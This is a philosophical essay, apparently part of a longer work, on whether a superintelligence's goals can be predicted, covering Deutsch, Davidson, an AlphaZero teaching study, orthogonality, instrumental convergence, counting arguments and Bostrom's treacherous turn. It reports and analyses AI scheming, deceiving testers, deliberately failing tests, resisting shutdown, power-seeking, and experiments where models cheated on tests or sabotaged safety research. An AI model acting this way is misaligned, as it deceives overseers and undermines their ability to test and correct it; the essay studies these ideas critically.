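In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares them to universal computers. Given enough time and memory, a cheap phone could run any program that a supercomputer can, so the two differ in speed and storage but not in what they can compute. Deutsch thinks human thought has become universal in a similar way, because people can guess at explanations, criticise them and build new concepts out of old ones, which leaves no explanation permanently out of reach. An AI might think faster and remember more, but people can also extend their own speed and memory with paper, libraries and machines. He regards the idea of a world that only other minds could explain as close to a belief in the supernatural.

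One can accept all of this about computers and still doubt the conclusion about people. Someone who works out Deep Blue's moves with pencil and paper needn't understand them, so being able to execute an AI's reasoning doesn't guarantee being able to understand it. Deutsch would agree that understanding also requires creating explanations. But his claim that humans can create explanations without limit is a conjecture about minds, and it lacks the kind of mathematical proof that Turing's work provides for the universality of computers.

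The more practical objection is that human speed, memory and lifespan are limited. Someone who reasoned at one step per second, sixteen hours a day for eighty years, would complete about 1.7 billion steps. A computer performing a trillion steps per second would complete as many in less than two milliseconds. An argument that people could understand in principle might therefore still be too long for anyone to finish, and a forecaster would have to finish it before the event.

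People partly escape these limits by dividing the work. In the 1998 discussion collected by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan remarked that reportedly no single person fully understood a Boeing 747, and argued that companies were already superintelligences of a kind because they make things too big for one mind. But engineers can understand a 747 part by part, and airlines can predict its behaviour well enough to sell tickets months ahead. We don't know whether a superintelligence's plans would also divide into parts that a person could understand. Good human designs tend to divide this way because people have to build and repair them, and an AI may have less need to work like that.

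Even if Deutsch is right, universality wouldn't make the future predictable. He holds that nobody can foresee the content of new knowledge before someone creates it, because foreseeing it would mean already having it. Humans might be able to understand every discovery a superintelligence makes and still learn of each one only afterwards.

### Davidson and the mind that nobody could interpret

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, offered a different reason to doubt that a mind could be wholly alien. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he asked what evidence anyone could have of creatures whose concepts humans cannot translate at all. An interpreter who meets a stranger has to work out what the stranger believes and what his words mean at the same time, and can only begin by assuming that he is right about most ordinary things. Philosophers call this assumption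 the principle of charity. For example, if the stranger makes a certain sound whenever it rains, and only then, the interpreter supposes that he believes it is raining and that the sound means "it is raining".

If no such guess ever works, the interpreter has no reason to think that the sounds are speech or that there are any beliefs behind them. Davidson concluded that any evidence that a creature's thoughts were entirely untranslatable would equally be evidence that it had no thoughts.

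The claim that a superintelligence will have motives and strategies, all of them unintelligible, is hard to defend, because crediting it with a strategy already means interpreting it as wanting a result and having beliefs about how to get it. If people couldn't make sense of any of its beliefs, they would have no grounds for calling it an agent. They would have to forecast its behavior as they forecast a storm or an epidemic, and it could still kill them.

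In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining people whose minds never develop past the age of nine and who therefore can't understand general relativity. If a philosopher among them used Davidson's reasoning to argue that no truths lay beyond their concepts, he would be wrong. Nagel saw no guarantee that the concepts of ordinary adults cover every truth either.

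Nagel's nine-year-olds would still understand a lot about adults, including when they are hungry, angry or in a hurry. Their understanding would be incomplete, and even a partial gap can make a forecast unreliable if it includes the aims that decide what happens to people. Humans could understand a superior mind almost entirely and still be unable to follow a few of its reasons, much as sceptical theists think God may have reasons for permitting evil that humans are in no position to judge.

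Davidson also argued against the partial version. When two parties share most of their beliefs, he said, no evidence could force an interpreter to attribute a remaining difference to alien concepts rather than different opinions. He may be right, but this helps a forecaster little. If an AI behaves intelligibly for years and then shuts down a country's power supply for reasons nobody can work out, it hardly matters whether people attribute this to strange concepts or strange beliefs. Davidson's argument defeats the claim that such a mind would be entirely opaque, but leaves open how much of it people could understand.

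### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Machines that already surpass people in narrow fields provide some evidence of how much people can follow. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and to teach them to some of the world's best players.

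When AlphaZero examines a position, its neural network produces long lists of numbers. The researchers treated a chess concept as a pattern in these numbers, and searched for simple patterns associated with sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred. They kept a pattern only if they could use it to teach the concept to another AI that didn't already know it, and only if they could reconstruct the pattern more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. The second test, for novelty, removed 27.1% of the patterns that had passed the first.

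Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The paper does not link the scores to individual players.

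| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles shown in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four improved, but the sample was small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean that the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and that the fourth player gained only one. No comparison group tried the second set without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Some of the improvement could be practice or luck.

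In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that looks harmless but weakens the black king's shelter, allowing a sound queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move but, after seeing the calculations, could explain in comments why the provocation was clever. The player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Teaching failed with another concept, in which AlphaZero gives up material and king safety for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the puzzle before the lesson but missed it in the one afterwards.

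This result counts against the strong claim in the staircase analogy, that people could not follow a superior mind even if it tried to explain itself. Humans, or at least lifelong experts, could learn some of what AlphaZero had found and they had not. The experiment can't show that they could learn all of it, because the researchers had discarded the concepts that proved hard to teach.

### Proofs checked before anyone could explain them

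In 2026, people came to accept mathematical results whose reasoning they could not yet follow. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had settled the famous question of whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down under the equations of fluid flow. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 more hours rewriting the proof in Lean.

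Lean is software that checks each step of a proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the Lean code passed and that mathematicians generally accepted the result as correct but learned little from the 166-page written version. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

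The agents produced around 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on this problem. A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need more than 800 years to read them all. But the finished proof is the length of a short book, so the amount of machine reasoning behind a result is a poor guide to how much people must read to follow it.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. Alpöge conceded in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct, but added that mathematicians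 had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Early accounts differ on how far outsiders had got in checking the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it, while the newspaper's later article said that nobody outside the team had yet reported matching the formal statement to the original problem.

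Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, which Claude had helped them write. The original had about 17 million lines of code. One new version, meant to be readable, has about 300,000, and the other, a compact one, has about 76,000. The next day Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced that he had finished checking the compact version and that the software tools had found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also reported favourable checks.

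Understanding has come more slowly. Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, has been writing an account of the ideas for human readers. The version dated 22 November is 265 pages long but still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate, less secure claim on the Navier–Stokes equations. Hindustan Times noted that they had yet to release a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

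So far, these proofs look like what Chomsky calls problems rather than mysteries. People are working through them, though it can take weeks or perhaps years to get from knowing that something is true to knowing why. Some kinds of knowledge also require little understanding. A mathematician who can't follow the proof can still rely on the theorem if she understands what it states and trusts the checker.

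### Why this says little about motives

Both cases concern the means to a goal that people had already set. The rules of chess define winning, and the grandmasters knew throughout that AlphaZero's goal was to win. In the mathematical cases, people chose the statement to prove. People could therefore judge the move or the proof without having to work out the ultimate goals of AlphaZero or Claude.

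Chess and mathematics also have standards of correctness that don't depend on the machine's reasons. Players can test a chess idea over the board, and Lean can reject a faulty step in a proof. Hindustan Times points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, so nobody in those fields can certify an unexplained answer this way. An AI's motives are even harder to check. Almost any motive is compatible with producing a flawless proof, and people would first need to agree on what would make a statement about an AI's motives true.

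The chess study hints at how people might come to understand a strange motive. AlphaZero sometimes chooses a slow win where a human would simplify the position and finish quickly. Schut and colleagues suggest that this is because its training included no penalty for taking longer, whereas people have limited time and energy. The behaviour looks alien but makes sense once someone knows what the training rewarded. The researchers could give this explanation because they knew AlphaZero's training objective, and because that objective, winning at chess, was simple.

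## What follows from not knowing what a superintelligence will want

People disagree about what follows if nobody knows a superintelligence's goals the way researchers knew AlphaZero's. Some conclude that no outcome is more likely than any other, so predicting extinction is as baseless as predicting utopia. Others conclude that extinction is likely.

Ignorance can support a confident forecast. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets, and has no idea which will win, can be almost certain that hers won't. Likewise, if almost every goal an AI might have would lead it to kill everyone, not knowing which goal it has is a reason to expect extinction.

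But the lottery forecast works only because the organisers give every ticket the same chance. People who say that no outcome is more likely than another divide probability evenly between broad outcomes, such as utopia, extinction and everything else. Those who think extinction is likely spread it more or less evenly over the goals a superintelligence might have, then count how many are deadly. Both arguments rely on some version of the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another, so anyone who rejects that principle has to give up both.

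### The case for extinction, premise by premise

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction, again arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. We can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot tea will melt within ten minutes, even though we can't predict where each of its molecules will be by then.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the book offers an extended metaphor and never lays out its premises cleanly. They can be put like this:

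1. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend.
2. Most of the goals it might acquire instead would leave no place for humans.
3. A capable agent with almost any goal takes resources, including those that people need to live.
4. People could not stop a superintelligence from doing so.
5. So if anyone builds a superintelligence by methods like today's, everyone dies.

The reason for premise 1 is that engineers don't write goals into a modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and several different goals may produce the same high-scoring behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which led to a taste for sweetness. Their descendants invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste but provide almost no energy. Before such sweeteners existed, no observer could have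 told whether people wanted energy or sweetness.

Premise 2 doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. Even a goal that mentions people may be better achieved without them. For example, an AI whose goal was to receive as many grateful messages as possible could get more from machines built to write them than from eight billion humans. In premise 3, people die because the AI uses their land, energy and materials for something else. Premise 4 is the claim about superior ability from the discussion of chess.

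The critics mainly object that the book's theory makes no prediction that data could refute. That is a fair objection to anyone who treats the conclusion as established, but the premises can be examined one at a time. Experiments can partly test premise 1, while premises 2 and 3 rest on two ideas that philosophers have studied in some detail.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. On this view, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily conclude that making paperclips is pointless. Planning skill is useful for any goal, so a planner that can work out how to make more paperclips can also work out how to make fewer.

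The thesis establishes only that certain combinations are possible, which leaves open how probable each one is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things a mind could want. He sets this possibility aside to examine what would follow if an AI's goals were random.

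Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals, cognitive improvement, better technology, and resources. Later writers add power. For example, an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of π can't calculate more of them after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own existence.

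Bostrom argues that because these things would help with most goals, most agents will pursue them. Gallow objects that a billion dollars would help him too, but he isn't likely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one, so anyone predicting catastrophe must show that an AI would be willing to disempower humanity completely to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every rival, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

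One reply is that gaining power would have only very small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. This is only partly convincing, because greater ability reduces the chance of failure whatever the agent wants. But how much the agent minds failing, or harming people along the way, depends on its goals.

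The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The argument depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and he contends that neither of the two main kinds, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the conclusion that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

### A choice between one outcome and three

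A small example shows how much we can predict by assuming an agent's goals are random. The agent can take outcome *a* now, or wait and choose later among *b*, *c* and *d*. We don't know what it wants, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so waiting is best three times in four. With 99 outcomes to choose from later, waiting would be best 99 times in 100.

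The figure depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose *b*, *c* and *d* are the same car in red, blue and green. If the agent doesn't care about colour, there are only two outcomes, and waiting is best half the time. Or suppose *a* is a holiday that the agent can spend in any of six towns, and it cares which. Then there are nine outcomes, three of which require waiting, so waiting is best a third of the time. The agent has the same options in every case, so to choose between a half, a third and three-quarters, we have to know which differences could matter to it, and that means already knowing something about its goals.

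It also matters whether waiting has a price. Let the values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let waiting cost the agent *c*, whatever it chooses later. The probability that waiting is still better is

3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4.

A cost of 0.25 reduces it to almost exactly half, and a cost of 0.5 reduces it to about 27%. So an agent can be likely to benefit from more options but unlikely to accept the cost of getting them.

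### More choices, but not survival

Gallow proves results of this kind for random desires. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected value to the agent, that high and low values are equally likely, and that the values of different worlds are independent. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two. This is consistent with the example above, because an agent that waits can later choose the best of three outcomes, while a one-off act commits it to whatever follows.

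If the random values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), an agent choosing among three or more acts is biased towards those that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result is worth as much as that result, while an even gamble between two results is worth their average, in which high and low values partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more often either the best or the worst option. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent's chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%, which is a modest bias.

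He also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, and in many simple cases a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will choose between two prizes, but could first change its desires so that it always picks the first. If it keeps its desires, it gets the prize it prefers, whereas changing them gets it the first prize even if it originally preferred the second. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that keeping one's goals belongs on Bostrom's list. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it currently has, because it no longer has the one it abandoned.

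Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive improvement, technology or resources. In his example, an agent can either stop safely, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to stop. Eliminating humanity could leave an AI with more future choices by removing a threat to them, or with fewer by removing the other agents who keep giving it things to decide.

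Even a bias towards extermination wouldn't make extermination likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### When an agent would choose power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gets results more favourable to instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values are independent.

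If one position offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of outcomes in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Tarsney thinks this partly supports the claim that survival is a common aim. Staying alive adds options without removing any, because a living agent can usually still do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do.

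Tarsney and Gallow's disagreement about survival is largely about how to count outcomes. Tarsney treats the agent being dead and the agent being alive but idle as the same outcome, which he admits is an idealisation. Gallow lets the agent care about the difference. If it does, staying alive and dying each allow outcomes that the other rules out.

Tarsney also proves that, without knowing something about an agent's goals, nobody can rank every pair of positions by power and predict that the agent will favour the more powerful one. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have a choice of two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the expected value of each position for two agents.

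| The agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. So we can't predict which position an unknown agent will choose by calling one of them "more powerful".

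This limit matters less if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent that maximises expected value would want such power, unless it expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AIs will do in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to controlling everything.

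Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents that want different things and won't defer are more likely to gain power at one another's expense. Tarsney doesn't defend the orthogonality thesis or the claim that alignment (giving AIs the goals people want them to have) will be hard. He also leaves open whether the goals of real AIs will be anything like random.

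### Counting goals

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes the assumption that an AI is more likely to have a certain kind of goal because more goals of that kind are possible. It criticizes an argument that AIs are likely to scheme, or pretend to share their makers' aims while pursuing others, because far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. The second premise of the case for extinction also infers how likely a bad goal is from how many goals are bad.

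They reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has about 430 million digits. Almost all the assignments that get the 992 examples right are wrong nearly everywhere else. Counting assignments would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise the examples and fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to generalise.

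Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately training some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks lay close to ones that ordinary training produces, yet ordinary training didn't produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't predict which network or goal training will select by counting the possible ones.

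Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the parody relies on counting the wrong things. Training selects settings of a network's internal numbers, and far more settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones. Counting settings would therefore lead us to expect networks to generalise. Byrnes thinks it would still lead us to expect bad goals, because neither a random goal nor the simplest possible goal would be human welfare.

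Another commenter questioned whether counting possible goals tells us much once some are given more weight than others. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6. Training data might narrow down an AI's goals in the same way. Defenders of the counting argument answered, without offering a calculation, that on any reasonable weighting the unwanted goals that fit the data still far outweigh the wanted ones.

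*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, takes a middle position. It compares goals to the chords of a circle, where the probability of drawing a long one "at random" depends on how you draw it. A critic replied that friendly goals are a tiny share of possible goals on almost any measure that doesn't have very specific information built into it. The author answered with an example from biology. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has produced clever animals with legs many times. Training is also a selection process, and it adds a great deal of specific information, much of it written by people. Nobody knows whether training can produce AIs that spare humans as reliably as evolution has produced clever animals with legs.

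Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody doesn't justify that figure, because a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They need positive evidence that training avoids schemers, and they mention some only briefly, such as that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little.

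### Futures that physics rules out

Forecasters may be able to narrow the range of likely outcomes without knowing an AI's goals. In the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the future is partly predictable whenever people have reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others. For example, Bill Clinton's victory over Bob Dole in 1996 wasn't certain beforehand, but people had reason to think it more likely than a Dole victory.

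Nielsen proposed starting with what physics rules out. Relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is one reason to think that no AI will do either. He added that people can find new limits in theories they already have. In 1982, for example, physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

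He conceded that these constraints may not be the interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about politics or economics after superintelligence. He suggested that an AI might have little reason to dominate humans if it wanted resources that they don't use. Humans and bacteria, for example, could each be called the dominant form of life on Earth. But bacteria are tiny and live almost everywhere, including inside people, while large animals living on land that people wanted to farm have often fared much worse.

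### Whether intelligence leads to morality

If a superintelligence discovered what was right and acted on it, people could forecast its goals from ethics. This would require that some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone wants, that better reasoners discover more of them, and that discovering an act is wrong gives an agent a decisive motive not to do it. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), David Chalmers connects this idea with Immanuel Kant's view that reason itself requires moral conduct, and contrasts it with David Hume's view that reason serves whatever desires an agent already has.

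The weakest link is the one from knowing what is right to wanting to do it. A fraudster can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. A Kantian may answer that the fraudster isn't fully rational. But a machine could plan brilliantly without being rational in that sense, and it would be no less dangerous. In 1998, Bostrom called it a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and adopt some worthy goal. He said that tendency was at most a law of human psychology, and that a superintelligence might be content to turn the universe into park benches.

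Many societies that learned more also came to condemn slavery and torture, which some people see as evidence for convergence. But the people in those societies already had some capacity for sympathy and needed one another's cooperation, and an AI might not have that capacity or that need.

Moral convergence wouldn't guarantee human survival either. If the true morality required agents to produce as much happiness as possible, a superintelligence might replace humans with minds that were happier and needed fewer resources. A forecaster would also have to know what the true morality was to predict a good outcome for people.

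### Whether builders can choose the goals

Bostrom's 1998 forecast, in which the creators' values define a few possible end states, could be right but not very informative, because it might be hard to work out what a world that maximised a given value would look like. Nobody knows, for example, what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could end up with unintended values, but only if somebody made a serious mistake. By 2014, he was arguing in his book *Superintelligence* that existential catastrophe might be the default outcome. The two forecasts differ mainly in how likely he thought that mistake was.

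A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) that offers some support to both. They trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. The training had failed to distinguish a simple unintended goal from the intended one, and a little more variety was enough to separate them. But the researchers could supply that variety only because they knew which confusion to look for.

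In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including the claim that AIs should enslave humans. This effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

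Researchers at Anthropic found something similar later that year. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways.

These results don't fit well with the idea that training gives an AI random goals, because the changes followed a recognisable pattern and the researchers found ways to prevent them. They also count against Bostrom's early confidence, since nobody who trains a model to write bad code intends to make it hostile to humanity. Forecasters have reason to expect an AI's goals to be related to its training, though not always in the way its builders planned. It is uncertain how far this applies to a superintelligence, partly because all these experiments measure behaviour, and an AI that recognised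 a test could behave well regardless of its goals.

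## Whether hidden motives make all evidence about an AI worthless

If an AI could pass every test by recognising that it was being tested, people might not learn whether a superintelligence was safe until it was too late to act. In 2015, John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compared this difficulty with an old dispute about whether suffering is evidence against God.

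### Suffering that seems pointless

An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would presumably allow suffering only for the sake of some greater good that required it. The evidential problem of evil turns this thought into an argument about what is probable:

1. If God exists, every evil is necessary for some greater good.
2. Some evils seem, even after long reflection, to be necessary for no greater good.
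3. So some evils probably are necessary for no greater good.
4. So God probably does not exist.

The philosopher William Rowe supported line 2 with the example of a fawn that burns in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering doesn't result from its own free will or improve its character.

Sceptical theists reject the step from line 2 to line 3. They think people shouldn't expect to see God's reasons, so failing to see a reason is no evidence that there isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of a doctor who drops a needle, looks at it and says it has no bacteria on it. The needle would look the same with bacteria on it, so looking gives the doctor no evidence that it is clean. Stephen Wykstra, who revived sceptical theism in 1984, proposed a general condition that, roughly, how things look supports a claim only if they would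 probably look different if the claim were false.

Michael Bergmann reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that nobody has good reason to think the goods people know about are representative of all the goods there are. He claims only that people can't tell whether the unknown goods are different, much as a gardener who has grown only habaneros can't say when other hot peppers flower.

### The treacherous turn

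Critics had an obvious reply to Bostrom's case for catastrophe in *Superintelligence*. Danaher calls this reply the empirical testing objection. Developers could keep the AI in a closed environment (a "box"), watch how it behaves in many simulated situations, and release it only if it seems harmless.

Bostrom describes a possibility he calls the treacherous turn. An AI with hostile goals, if it is clever enough, will see that acting friendly is the way to be released from confinement. It will therefore behave well while it is weak and reveal its goals only when people can no longer stop it. Until then, a friendly AI and a hostile one would look the same to testers.

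The AI could also fail hard tests on purpose so that nobody worries about how capable it has become. Bostrom suggests that it might even accept its own destruction if it concludes that the programmers will replace it with an AI that has similar goals.

Danaher admits it isn't obvious whether Bostrom thinks any amount of testing could be enough, but reads Bostrom as deeply sceptical. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling an AI, doubts that developers will allow for it, and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. Danaher adds that Bostrom takes threats to humanity's survival seriously even when they are improbable. This is weaker support for Danaher's reading, because someone can take a small risk seriously without treating evidence as worthless. Danaher suggests that a risk of 5% or 10% might be enough to worry about, but anyone who arrives at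 5% after testing an AI has relied on the tests.

He acknowledges several differences between the two cases:

- God is maximally intelligent and powerful, while a superintelligence merely exceeds humans.
- God is supposed to have created everything, so everything in the world is some evidence of God's character. An AI in a box provides much less.
- Sceptical theists refuse to infer real evil from apparent evil, while Bostrom refuses to infer real goodness from apparent goodness.
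- Belief in God affects nearly everything else a person believes, while the treacherous turn affects only beliefs about AIs.

Another difference matters more for forecasting, which is that sceptical theists doubt the inference because they don't know God's reasons, while Bostrom doubts it because he thinks he knows the AI's. He thinks it wants to get out and that good behaviour will achieve this. Similarly, someone who has only watched traffic beside a speed camera should doubt that everyone drives so slowly elsewhere, and that doubt comes from understanding why drivers slow down. Bostrom's position is closest to sceptical theism when he warns of deceptions too long-term for people to follow.

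### An absurdity or a reason to stop

Critics of sceptical theism often argue that it has intolerable consequences. Danaher imagines a walker who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If the walker thinks that any suffering may, for all anyone knows, serve a greater good, they have no clear reason to call an ambulance. The critics treat such consequences as a reason to reject the scepticism.

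Danaher's first conclusion about AI is a reductio, an argument that rejects an idea because it leads to absurdity:

1. People ought to abandon or revise any idea that commits them to absurd beliefs.
2. The treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs.
3. So people ought to abandon or revise it.

He supports the second premise in two ways. First, he argues that engineers routinely and successfully judge machines by their past performance, yet if an AI could hide its intelligence, a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be a superintelligence waiting to act. Second, he compares Bostrom's doubt with David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves the sun will rise tomorrow. People can accept Hume's logic and still plan for the morning. Jonback sets out an objection of the same form in *Why skeptical theists*. According to this objection, people can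 surely give some probability to the claim that God hasn't deceived them about reality, but theists couldn't if sceptical theism were true, so sceptical theism is false.

Danaher's other conclusion is an a fortiori argument, one that says a position's own logic supports something stronger. He doesn't number its premises, but it runs roughly like this:

1. To prepare for a superintelligence, people must consider everything it would be able to do, including what seems outlandish to them.
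2. People can conceive of only a sliver of those possibilities, and have no idea how likely it would be to pursue any of them.
3. So neither good behaviour nor apparent benefits can show that an AI is safe in the long run.
4. So people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the treacherous turn.

To support the second premise, he quotes Kevin Warwick, who asks how anyone could reason with a machine that thinks in "dimensions you can't conceive of". He also thinks this argument is more persuasive than its religious counterpart because the evidence available from a boxed AI is limited.

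Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions. He leaves open how plausible a scenario must be before it counts in the debate, which he calls the modal standard.

The comparison with Hume is the weaker part of the reductio, because a hostile AI, unlike the sun, would benefit from seeming reliable. The Watson example is stronger, since nobody should take seriously the idea that Watson was hiding something. But the a fortiori argument also goes too far. If people can't tell whether an AI's apparent benefits are real, they also can't tell whether stopping AI research would have terrible long-run effects.

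### Whether the sceptic can still make predictions

Sceptical theists usually want to keep their arguments for God. Lovering (2009), in *On what god would do*, argues that they can't, because every argument for God's existence depends on some claim about what God would do. For example, Robin Collins argues that the universe seems finely tuned for life, as we should expect if God exists, because a good God would want there to be intelligent beings. But if nobody can tell whether God would let a fawn burn, it's hard to see how anybody can tell what kind of universe God would create.

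He sets out three possible positions, each of which has a counterpart in the debate about superintelligence.

| What people can know | Lovering's objection for theists | The equivalent for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never what God would do | They lose every positive argument for God. | Nobody can predict that it will take resources or that it will be kind. |
| Always what God would do | They lose their main reply to the problem of evil. | Nobody can call its reasons unintelligible. |
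| Sometimes what God would do | They need a principled way to say when. | Forecasters need a principled way to say when. |

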